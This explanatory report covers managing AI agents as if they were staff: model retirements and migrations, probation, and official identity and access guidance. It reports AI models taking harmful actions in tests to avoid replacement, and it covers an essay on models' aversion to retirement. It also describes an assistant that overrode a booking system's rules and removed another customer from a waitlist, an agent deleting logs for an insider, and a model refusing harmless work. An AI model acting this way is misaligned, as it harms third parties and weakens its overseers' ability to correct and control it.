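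The manufacturer can find out how well its own process works by retiring a test agent. It would give the agent two helpers and a typical set of credentials, including a shared key, then ask the IT team to shut it down. A separate program would try every credential once a second and record when each one stopped working. The firm could then learn, without any harm, whether the payment service still accepts a token after 50 minutes or a key still works the next morning.

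## Anthropic's model retirements: when the model under an agent is replaced

The manufacturer can choose when to retire its invoice agent, but not when the model's developer retires the model it runs on. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a year old, would stop working on its platform on November 30. A firm whose agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 had two months to move the agent to another model, keeping the same name, account and permissions.

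### From notice to retirement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes a deprecated model, which still works but has a retirement date, from a retired one, which no longer works. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It emails customers who use the model through its own API and recommends a replacement, such as Sonnet 5.5 for Sonnet 4.5.

If the firm does nothing, every request the agent's software sends after the retirement date returns an error, and invoices go unpaid until somebody changes the model. This failure is inconvenient but easy to notice. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make, warned customers that their automations would fail this way when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

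Agents that reach Claude through another company may lose a model before Anthropic retires it, or be moved to a new model without failing. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that its Copilot coding assistant would drop Sonnet 4.5 on September 1, three months before Anthropic did. Microsoft's Copilot Studio began moving agents from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 earlier, on May 30, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had 30 days to test the new model and could postpone the move once, by another 30 days. Microsoft then switched the remaining agents automatically and left their settings, security and access controls unchanged.

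Microsoft presents the unchanged controls as reassurance, and they do save the firm some work. But if Ruth had built her agent in Copilot Studio and ignored the notice, a different model would have started handling payments in June with all of the old model's permissions. No error message would have prompted anyone to check its work.

### Fixed versions and moving names

A firm can also change models by accident if its agent's settings use an alias, a model name that moves to newer versions, instead of a name that always refers to the same version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and advised customers to use specific versions for live work. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model name since the 4.6 generation refers to one fixed version, even though the names no longer contain a date. An OpenAI research manager quoted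 by Willison (2025) said that the company never silently changes the models in its API, with the explicit exception of one whose name ends in "latest".

Even a fixed version can behave slightly differently from month to month. Anthropic doesn't alter the model itself, but it may update the software around it, such as the safety filters. The manufacturer's monthly sample of invoices is therefore useful even when the model's name hasn't changed.

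### OpenAI's longer notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized versions, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, six months after the notice, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months, from October 14 to January 14. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice, and a customer on its forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". A firm can expect six months' notice but can't be certain of it.

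Customers sometimes get a model's retirement date changed. OpenAI (2026) restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some subscribers said they needed more time, then withdrew it again in February 2026. A manufacturer with one invoice agent is unlikely to get a date changed on its own, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep running an old model.

Suppliers also retire products other than models. OpenAI set November 30 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, and Evals, a service for testing models. A firm that kept its graded invoices only in Evals could have lost those test cases just when it needed them to choose a new model.

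### Why a model change isn't like a staff change

When Anthropic retires the model under an agent, the new model takes over the old one's account and authority on its first day, whereas a departing employee's successor gets a new account, goes through screening and has to earn the same authority. Anthropic also chooses the retirement date, and all its other customers using the old model lose it at about the same time.

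The manufacturer can't keep a retired model for an extra month to train its successor, as it might with Dana if she agreed. If it runs 50 copies of the agent on that model, it loses all 50 at once.

The agent's record can also mislead people, because a dashboard that shows 14 months of results under one employee number may combine the work of two models. If the first made serious errors in 2% of invoices and the second makes them in 5%, the long-run average will barely rise in the second model's first month or two. The firm should start a new record on the day of the change and label it with the exact model version.

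### What Anthropic keeps

When Anthropic retires a model, it keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to preserve them for at least as long as the company exists, for every publicly released model and any model in significant internal use. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it and to keep the transcript with a report on how people used the model. It promised to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but not to act on them.

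The company gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study old models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is model welfare, since models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences that retirement affects.

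Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the retirement of Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first full retirement under the new rules. Paid subscribers can still use Opus 3, and others can apply for access through the API. The model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

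Anthropic has since retired seven more models without committing to do the same for them. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly with their number, which is a good reason to preserve the weights of all of them and run only a few.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to how developers retire models. Starlight's evidence is that many models, especially older Claude models, express a strong aversion to being retired. Newer models do so less, which Starlight suspects is a sign of psychological damage. A simpler explanation is that developers train models on how to discuss retirement. In the document that sets out Claude's intended values, Anthropic says it will offer Claude relevant facts, such as that it doesn't delete the weights. A model's calm or distress in an interview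 is not strong evidence of what it experiences, if it experiences anything, and Anthropic warns that the context can bias the answers.

These commitments change little for the manufacturer. An exit interview with Dana covers the firm's own systems, while Anthropic asks the model about its development and use in general. Preserved weights don't help a customer who can't run them. If an auditor asks in March 2027 why the agent paid a forged invoice in October 2026, the firm will have to rely on its logs.

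### A migration from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5

The table shows how the manufacturer could have used the 61 days between notice and retirement.

| Dates in 2026 | Work | Who pays the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 to October 13 | Find every agent that uses Sonnet 4.5, change its settings, and replay old invoices | The agent on Sonnet 4.5 |
| October 14 to 27 | Run both models on new invoices | The agent on Sonnet 4.5 |
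| October 28 to November 24 | Let Sonnet 5.5 draft payments | A clerk, who approves each draft |
| November 25 to 29 | Allow small payments without prior approval | The agent on Sonnet 5.5 |
| November 30 | Lose the option of returning to Sonnet 4.5 | The agent on Sonnet 5.5 |

For the inventory, Anthropic customers can export a file showing their usage by API key and model. The file can't distinguish agents that share a key, so the firm's own register should list each agent's model version and platform. OpenAI also publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, which a short program could compare with the register every morning.

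Changing the settings can remove a safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five settings that the new model rejects. One of them forced the model to call a particular tool. The manufacturer might have used this setting to make the agent check every supplier's bank details. Anthropic suggests instead telling the model in its instructions when to use the tool, but the model can still answer without calling it. The PocketOS deletion showed how weak such an instruction can be. It would be safer for the payment software to reject any payment without a completed check.

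Sonnet 5.5 also declines more kinds of request than Sonnet 5, and harmless work can trigger a refusal. Customers can have some refused requests retried automatically on Sonnet 5. An agent that the firm approved on Sonnet 5.5 will then occasionally run on Sonnet 5, so the firm should test it on both.

### Replay and side-by-side running

Suppose the manufacturer runs Sonnet 5.5 on the year's 1,764 graded invoices, and it makes serious errors on 30 of them, compared with 36 for Sonnet 4.5. Only 10 of the invoices are the same for both models, so the new model has corrected errors on 26 invoices and made new ones on 20.

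If the two models were equally accurate, chance alone would split those 46 invoices at least as unevenly as 26 to 20 about 46% of the time, so the replay hasn't shown that Sonnet 5.5 is better. The 20 new errors deserve more attention than the totals, because the clerks have learned to watch for the old ones.

The manufacturer should also run Sonnet 4.5 on any test it may later want for comparison, and save the answers before November 30. After that, it could get new answers only from a platform with a later retirement date. Sonnet 4, for example, is still available on Google Cloud and on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, although Anthropic retired it in June.

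While the old and new models run side by side, the new one needs its own identity with read-only access so that it can't pay an invoice the old one has already paid. If the two disagree on 3% of 5,000 invoices a month, a clerk has 150 to settle, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes each. The clerk should also check a random sample of the invoices the models agree on, since both may have made the same mistake.

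### Approval and rollback

The sponsor and everyone else who approved the original agent should then approve the new one. Their approval should name the model version, instructions, tools and any second model that handles refused requests. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the running agent is the one they approved.

A rollback has to restore the old instructions as well as the old model, because the firm will probably have rewritten the instructions for the new model. In the schedule above, the manufacturer has only five days to discover a problem with unapproved payments and return to Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft gives Copilot Studio customers 30 days to switch back after an automatic upgrade, if they turn on the option. The manufacturer could gain time by moving its Polish agent first and leaving the German and French agents on the old model for another two weeks.

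After the retirement date, the firm needs a second approved model or enough clerks to do the work. At five minutes an invoice, processing 5,000 invoices a month takes 417 hours, or two to three full-time clerks. A firm that has cut its accounts team because the agent works well may no longer have them.

### Whether the new model should restart probation

Under the Agentic Trust Framework's reset rule, an agent with a new model needs at least six weeks before it can pay suppliers without prior approval, and at least 14 weeks to reach the framework's highest level. A firm that prepares quickly can fit the six weeks into Anthropic's 60 days' notice, but the full 14 weeks fit only within OpenAI's six months' notice.

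Full restarts would keep an agent restricted most of the time if the firm adopted every new release. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates seem to fall a year after each model's release, which implies that it released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about eight weeks apart on average. OpenAI's pace is similar. The software support tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. An agent that restarted with each new Opus model would spend six weeks out of every eight unable to pay anyone without approval, and would never reach the highest level.

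At 5,000 invoices a month, clerks would spend about 192 hours processing invoices themselves during the first two weeks, when the agent can only read. They would spend another 77 hours approving its payments, at one minute each, over the next four weeks. Six restarts a year would take roughly 1,600 hours, close to a full-time job. If the old model keeps working through the first two weeks, as in the schedule above, each restart would take about 83 hours instead of 269.

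The manufacturer could also upgrade less often. Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months, so a firm that started with it and stayed until the end faced one restart in that time. But newer models may be safer. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so a firm that put off the upgrade to avoid another probation period would have kept an agent that was easier to trick.

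But a newer model isn't safer in every respect. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, such as deception, Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.8, a more capable model that was already available. A firm that moved from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 to save money would have got a newer model that did worse on those tests.

The old model's record therefore shouldn't count toward the new one's promotion, any more than Dana's good work would count for her successor. However, the manufacturer can build the new record much faster than the first, because it has already tested the permissions and has graded invoices to replay. Good results from the replay and the side-by-side run could replace most of the read-only stage. The approval stage could end after a set number of payments, provided the clerks catch the errors the firm planted among them.

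The firm should rerun all its tests with hostile invoices, because wording that failed to fool the old model may work on the new one. It should also return the payment limit to €500 at first, to limit the cost of early mistakes.

Some jobs need a longer live trial. Matching invoices to orders is easy to test by replaying past cases, because the right answer doesn't depend on which model does the work. But if the agent also negotiates prices by email, the old messages show only how suppliers replied to the old model. A more lenient successor could give up discounts for weeks before anyone notices in the monthly accounts.

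## NIST and allied guidance: which personnel and account controls officials apply to agents

The manufacturer has so far had to write its own rules for an agent's identity, access, model changes and retirement. Government agencies have begun to publish guidance on these matters, but very little of it binds a private firm. Most of it extends account controls, such as unique identities and least privilege, to agents. Officials have written much less about the personnel controls that apply when Dana changes jobs or leaves.

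### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products. NIST publishes a concept paper well before a standard, to find out whether a project is worth doing and what it should cover. If this project goes ahead, its main product will be a guide to an example system built in the center's laboratories.

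The proposed project covers agents that a firm runs in its own systems. Possible uses include everyday office work, security analysis, and developing and releasing software. The project excludes models that only answer questions, and postpones work on agents from untrusted outside sources. The invoice agent would be in scope when it reads the manufacturer's own purchase orders. But when it signs in to a supplier's website, the supplier is dealing with another firm's agent, which the first project doesn't cover. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, says existing bot detection mainly blocks automation and can't confirm that a customer has authorized an agent.

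Much of the paper consists of questions, including how firms should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The Drift breach showed that a good answer would have to cover a lot, since customers had to revoke some keys themselves at each outside service.

Least privilege is hard to set when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The manufacturer could run its agent on old invoices with every change blocked, list the blocked requests, and grant only the permissions that a person judges necessary. This would miss rare needs, such as a correction needed only at the end of the tax year, so the agent would still need a way to request more permissions.

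Booth and colleagues also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. A manager may be allowed to see each team's headcount and total salary bill. If an agent combines the two, it reveals the exact salary of anyone in a one-person team. Each request is within the manager's permissions, so checking each file separately wouldn't catch the disclosure.

NIST is considering six standards for the project. The invoice agent could use them as follows:

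| Standard | What it could do for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Prove to other systems which program is running |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service which manager signed in and gave consent |
| OAuth | Carry the permission to read a mailbox or pay a supplier |
| Model Context Protocol | Connect the agent to its tools |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide whether policy allows a request, and change permissions after an event |
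| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's accounts in several applications |

System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) comes closest to the joiner-mover-leaver process. Next Generation Access Control may be the most useful for an unpredictable agent, because an event such as the addition of a new tool can trigger a change in the agent's permissions.

### Over 600 responses and a planned project

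The comment period ended on April 2, and the paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. The notice still calls the demonstration project "planned", so firms don't yet have a finished example to copy. The center says on its NIST project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that it has released a summary of the comments on a resource hub. It now publishes material in stages and accepts comments at any time.

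The page uses "SI" where the concept paper used "AI" because an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project still concerns the same kind of agent. NIST left its older documents unchanged, and some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

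Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a separate consultation on agent security and received more than 500 responses. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarizes filings in which companies including Okta and Cloudflare called for unique agent credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta sells identity management, so it stands to gain from stronger identity controls, but the Drift and PocketOS cases also support them.

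### Five practices that NIST warns against

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the concept paper, drew on the public comments in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. They argue that firms rushing to use agents are bringing back habits that security staff have spent decades trying to eliminate.

Fisher and Galluzzo start with shared credentials. An employee who gives an agent a password lets the agent impersonate them. This is a particular problem in finance and health care, where firms often need to prove who was responsible for an action so that the person can't later deny it. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

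Long-lived API keys are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working, but firms often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. The post recommends short-lived tokens that cover a narrow set of actions and work at only one service. It also suggests the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol, which requires the sender of a token to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The protocol doesn't help if the thief also gets the private key. It also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a misled agent still has both the token and the key.

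Replacing API keys with OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow access, since a firm can issue an OAuth token that permits almost everything. Fisher and Galluzzo consider broad access more dangerous when agents have it than when people do, because agents work faster and may try several unexpected routes to a goal. They also want firms to clean up old credentials, like the one the PocketOS agent found.

Fourth, Fisher and Galluzzo warn about agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, much as Kiro worked under an engineer's role. These agents are also hard to list in a central register. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will keep running agents locally, and recommend confining the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

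The post's last warning is about relying too heavily on human approval. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve". Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence that constant requests wear people down. Fisher and Galluzzo add that an agent may ask for a password mid-task, and a user in the habit of answering its questions may supply it. As a remedy, they point to having users approve whole plans, which Claude Code already offers.

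Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that existing identity standards are the foundation for secure agents. Their case is strong for the first four practices, since short-lived tokens and separate identities are already available. It is weaker for human approval, where they concede that standards may not exist. They also mention several newer specifications for passing permissions along a chain of agents, which suggests that existing standards don't yet handle sub-agents well.

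### What permissions can't control

In a comment on the post, a reader objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." An invoice agent allowed to pay existing suppliers up to €10,000 can still send €9,000 to the wrong one.

Another reader pointed out that each step an agent takes can be valid while the whole task goes beyond what the user wanted. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is allowed to read the customer list, write summaries and email suppliers. It could then email a supplier a summary of the customer list without further permission.

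An AI agent's actions can affect people other than its user, as a small case in August 2026 shows. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, cites a news report that an AI assistant got its user into gym classes by changing an Australian booking system to accept reservations earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo that. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting it. Better permissions in the gym's system would have solved part of the problem by preventing one customer's software from removing another customer from the list.

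Narrower permissions can reduce the gap between what an agent may do and what its user wants. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a permission in detail. The manufacturer might allow one payment of €1,840 to one named supplier for one invoice. But somebody has to work out those details first, which is most of the job the agent was supposed to do. If the agent supplies them and has misread the invoice, the permission will be wrong too.

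The objection is right about what permissions can do, but a firm still needs them to limit the damage, and it needs other checks to find out whether the work is correct. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes requiring agents to pass a behavioral safety certification before they act in sensitive settings. This would resemble a professional license, but like a probation record it would have to lapse whenever the firm changed the agent's model, instructions or tools.

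### The missing SP 800-53 overlay

NIST plans to adapt its SP 800-53 catalog of controls to agents through an overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls for a particular technology, modify them, add guidance and set the values they leave open. An overlay for agents could shorten a time limit from 72 hours to five minutes. It could also specify how PS-5, the control for personnel transfers, applies to an agent whose instructions have changed.

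NIST hasn't published a draft that applies personnel and account controls to AI agents. In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a series of five volumes, the last of which covers agents. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June and complete the series in 2027. That schedule has probably slipped. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on October 20 and has only a concept paper and a January outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as credit decisions.

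NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, according to slides from a May workshop, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). NIST's sample wording for a related document calls for unique, traceable agent identities, tightly limited access, and secrets kept in approved vaults instead of in code or prompts.

The sample refers to AC-2, the account management control, and to IA-1 through IA-11 on identification and authentication. It omits IA-12, which requires evidence that a person is who they claim to be, and all of the personnel controls. These references support only one entry, so the finished document may include other controls elsewhere. Still, they are consistent with treating an agent as software with an account. That makes sense for identity, but someone will still have to write an equivalent of the personnel transfer control for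 agents.

### The joint guidance from six agencies

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on May 1, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026).

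The agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work well for agents, but they still recommend much of what a firm does when an employee joins. Each agent should have its own identity and keys. The firm should list it in a trusted registry, refuse access to any agent that isn't listed, and regularly compare the registry with the agents running.

Suppose the manufacturer's registry lists 40 agents and its logs show 43 running, 38 of which are in the registry. Five running agents are therefore unregistered, and two registered agents are idle. The firm should block the five until it finds out who wants them, and ask the sponsors of the other two whether they still need them. Someone could run this check every week with a short program.

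The guidance also recommends something close to probation, in which a firm introduces an agent in phases, widens its access as evaluations justify it, and takes access back after failures. Unlike the Agentic Trust Framework, the guidance doesn't specify a number of weeks or an accuracy threshold. This lets each firm fit the trial to the job, but it also lets an impatient manager end a phase after only two days without problems.

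Monitoring is much closer than it would be for a human employee. The agencies want firms to record an agent's tool calls, memory use, decisions and permission changes, and to keep agents from editing the logs. In one of their examples, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider doesn't belong to the IT group that should control the logs. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

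For powerful actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials and a new cryptographic proof of identity before each call. They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. This is compatible with Fisher and Galluzzo's warning if the firm requires approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

The agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks on an agent's task definition, which can detect a change of job, though the agencies don't describe them that way. The manufacturer could store a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions and have the agent's host program check the current instructions against it before each run. After Ruth's colleague rewrote the instructions in June, the check would have failed and the agent would have stopped. Of the official recommendations, this comes closest to a mover process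 for agents, and it doesn't depend on HR.

The agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker, because the extra approvals add little if all the agents run on the same model. One agent and a fixed rule, such as the two-day hold on payments to new accounts, would protect the firm better.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this strictly would let its invoice agent flag mismatches but probably not pay suppliers, and BNY's payment repairs would be hard to justify. Yet the same document explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions, so the agencies may have expected firms to use agents for riskier tasks anyway, as many already do.

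### Singapore's framework and OWASP's list

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, firms should limit an agent's risks before using it, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and prepare the staff who will work with it.

For onboarding, the framework recommends giving each agent an identity that the firm can link to a person, department or supervising agent. Employees who delegate work to an agent shouldn't be able to give it more authority than they have. That rule would stop a junior clerk from using an agent to approve payments, but it wouldn't have helped at AWS, where the engineer's own role was too broad. The framework also supports testing before release, a gradual rollout, continued monitoring, and ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

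Singapore's framework gives more attention than the other texts to employees who work alongside agents. It warns that staff may lose basic skills if agents take over the entry-level work they used to learn from. At the manufacturer, a clerk who has never processed an invoice would have trouble judging whether the agent had done it correctly, and couldn't take over if the model became unavailable.

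In 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of the top ten risks for non-human identities. The first is improper offboarding, which means leaving an account or key active after the firm no longer needs it. The list also includes leaked secrets, excessive privileges, long-lived secrets, poor separation of test and live systems, and reuse of one identity by several programs. PocketOS had several of these problems at once.

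The last item on OWASP's list is human use of a non-human identity. If Dana signs in with the invoice agent's account to get around her payment limit, the log records her actions as the agent's. Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't prevent this, so the firm has to keep the agent's credentials away from staff as carefully as it keeps theirs away from the agent.

OWASP's ranking covers software accounts in general, so it can't show how often agents cause each problem. It still makes the joint guidance look incomplete, because the six agencies cover designing, developing, deploying and operating agents but have no section on retiring them. Their registry would help, since removing an agent from it should end the agent's access to systems that check the registry, but an outside payment service probably doesn't check it.

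A separate Australian text, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, fills part of this gap. It supplements the technical standard for AI in government and warns that failing to retire agents promptly can leave lingering access and lead to unintended activity. The section on retirement, *Decommission*, says agencies "must" securely decommission or repurpose an AI system's computing resources, and adds the secure shutdown of individual agents.

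### Rules and advice compared

The table compares how NIST's early documents, the joint guidance and Singapore's framework treat each employee control.

| Employee control | NIST | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity on joining | Keeps it, with a unique identity for each agent | Keeps it and adds a registry | Keeps it and links the agent to a person, department or supervising agent |
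| Screening | No agent version yet | Replaces it with security tests | Replaces it with testing before release |
| Starting access | Keeps least privilege, but Booth and colleagues ask how to set it | Keeps it and adds just-in-time credentials | Keeps it and caps it at the delegating user's authority |
| Probation | No agent version yet | Keeps it as phased deployment | Keeps it as a gradual rollout |
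| Periodic review | Lists access review as a possible topic | Adds continuous monitoring | Adds continuous monitoring |
| Change of job | Asks whether permissions can follow a change of context | Replaces HR notice with checks on the agent's task | No equivalent of an HR transfer |
| Departure | Asks how to revoke keys | Omits retirement as a stage | Covers taking a faulty agent offline |

Little of this material is binding. SP 800-53 binds most US federal agencies, and its AC-2 control covers software accounts, so an agency that opens such an account for an AI agent must already approve, monitor and review it, whether or not NIST finishes the overlay. The Australian standard is worded as a requirement but is written for government agencies.

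The other documents either give advice or help prepare it. NIST asks for comments in its concept paper, and its blog post creates no duties. The joint guidance ends with a disclaimer that the material is general and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Singapore's framework is voluntary, though the country's existing laws still apply to an agent's actions. OWASP cannot enforce its list.

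A contract can make advice binding. If a large customer requires the manufacturer to follow the joint guidance, the manufacturer should ask about the sentence on low-risk tasks before signing, because otherwise it could be in breach the first time its agent pays a supplier.
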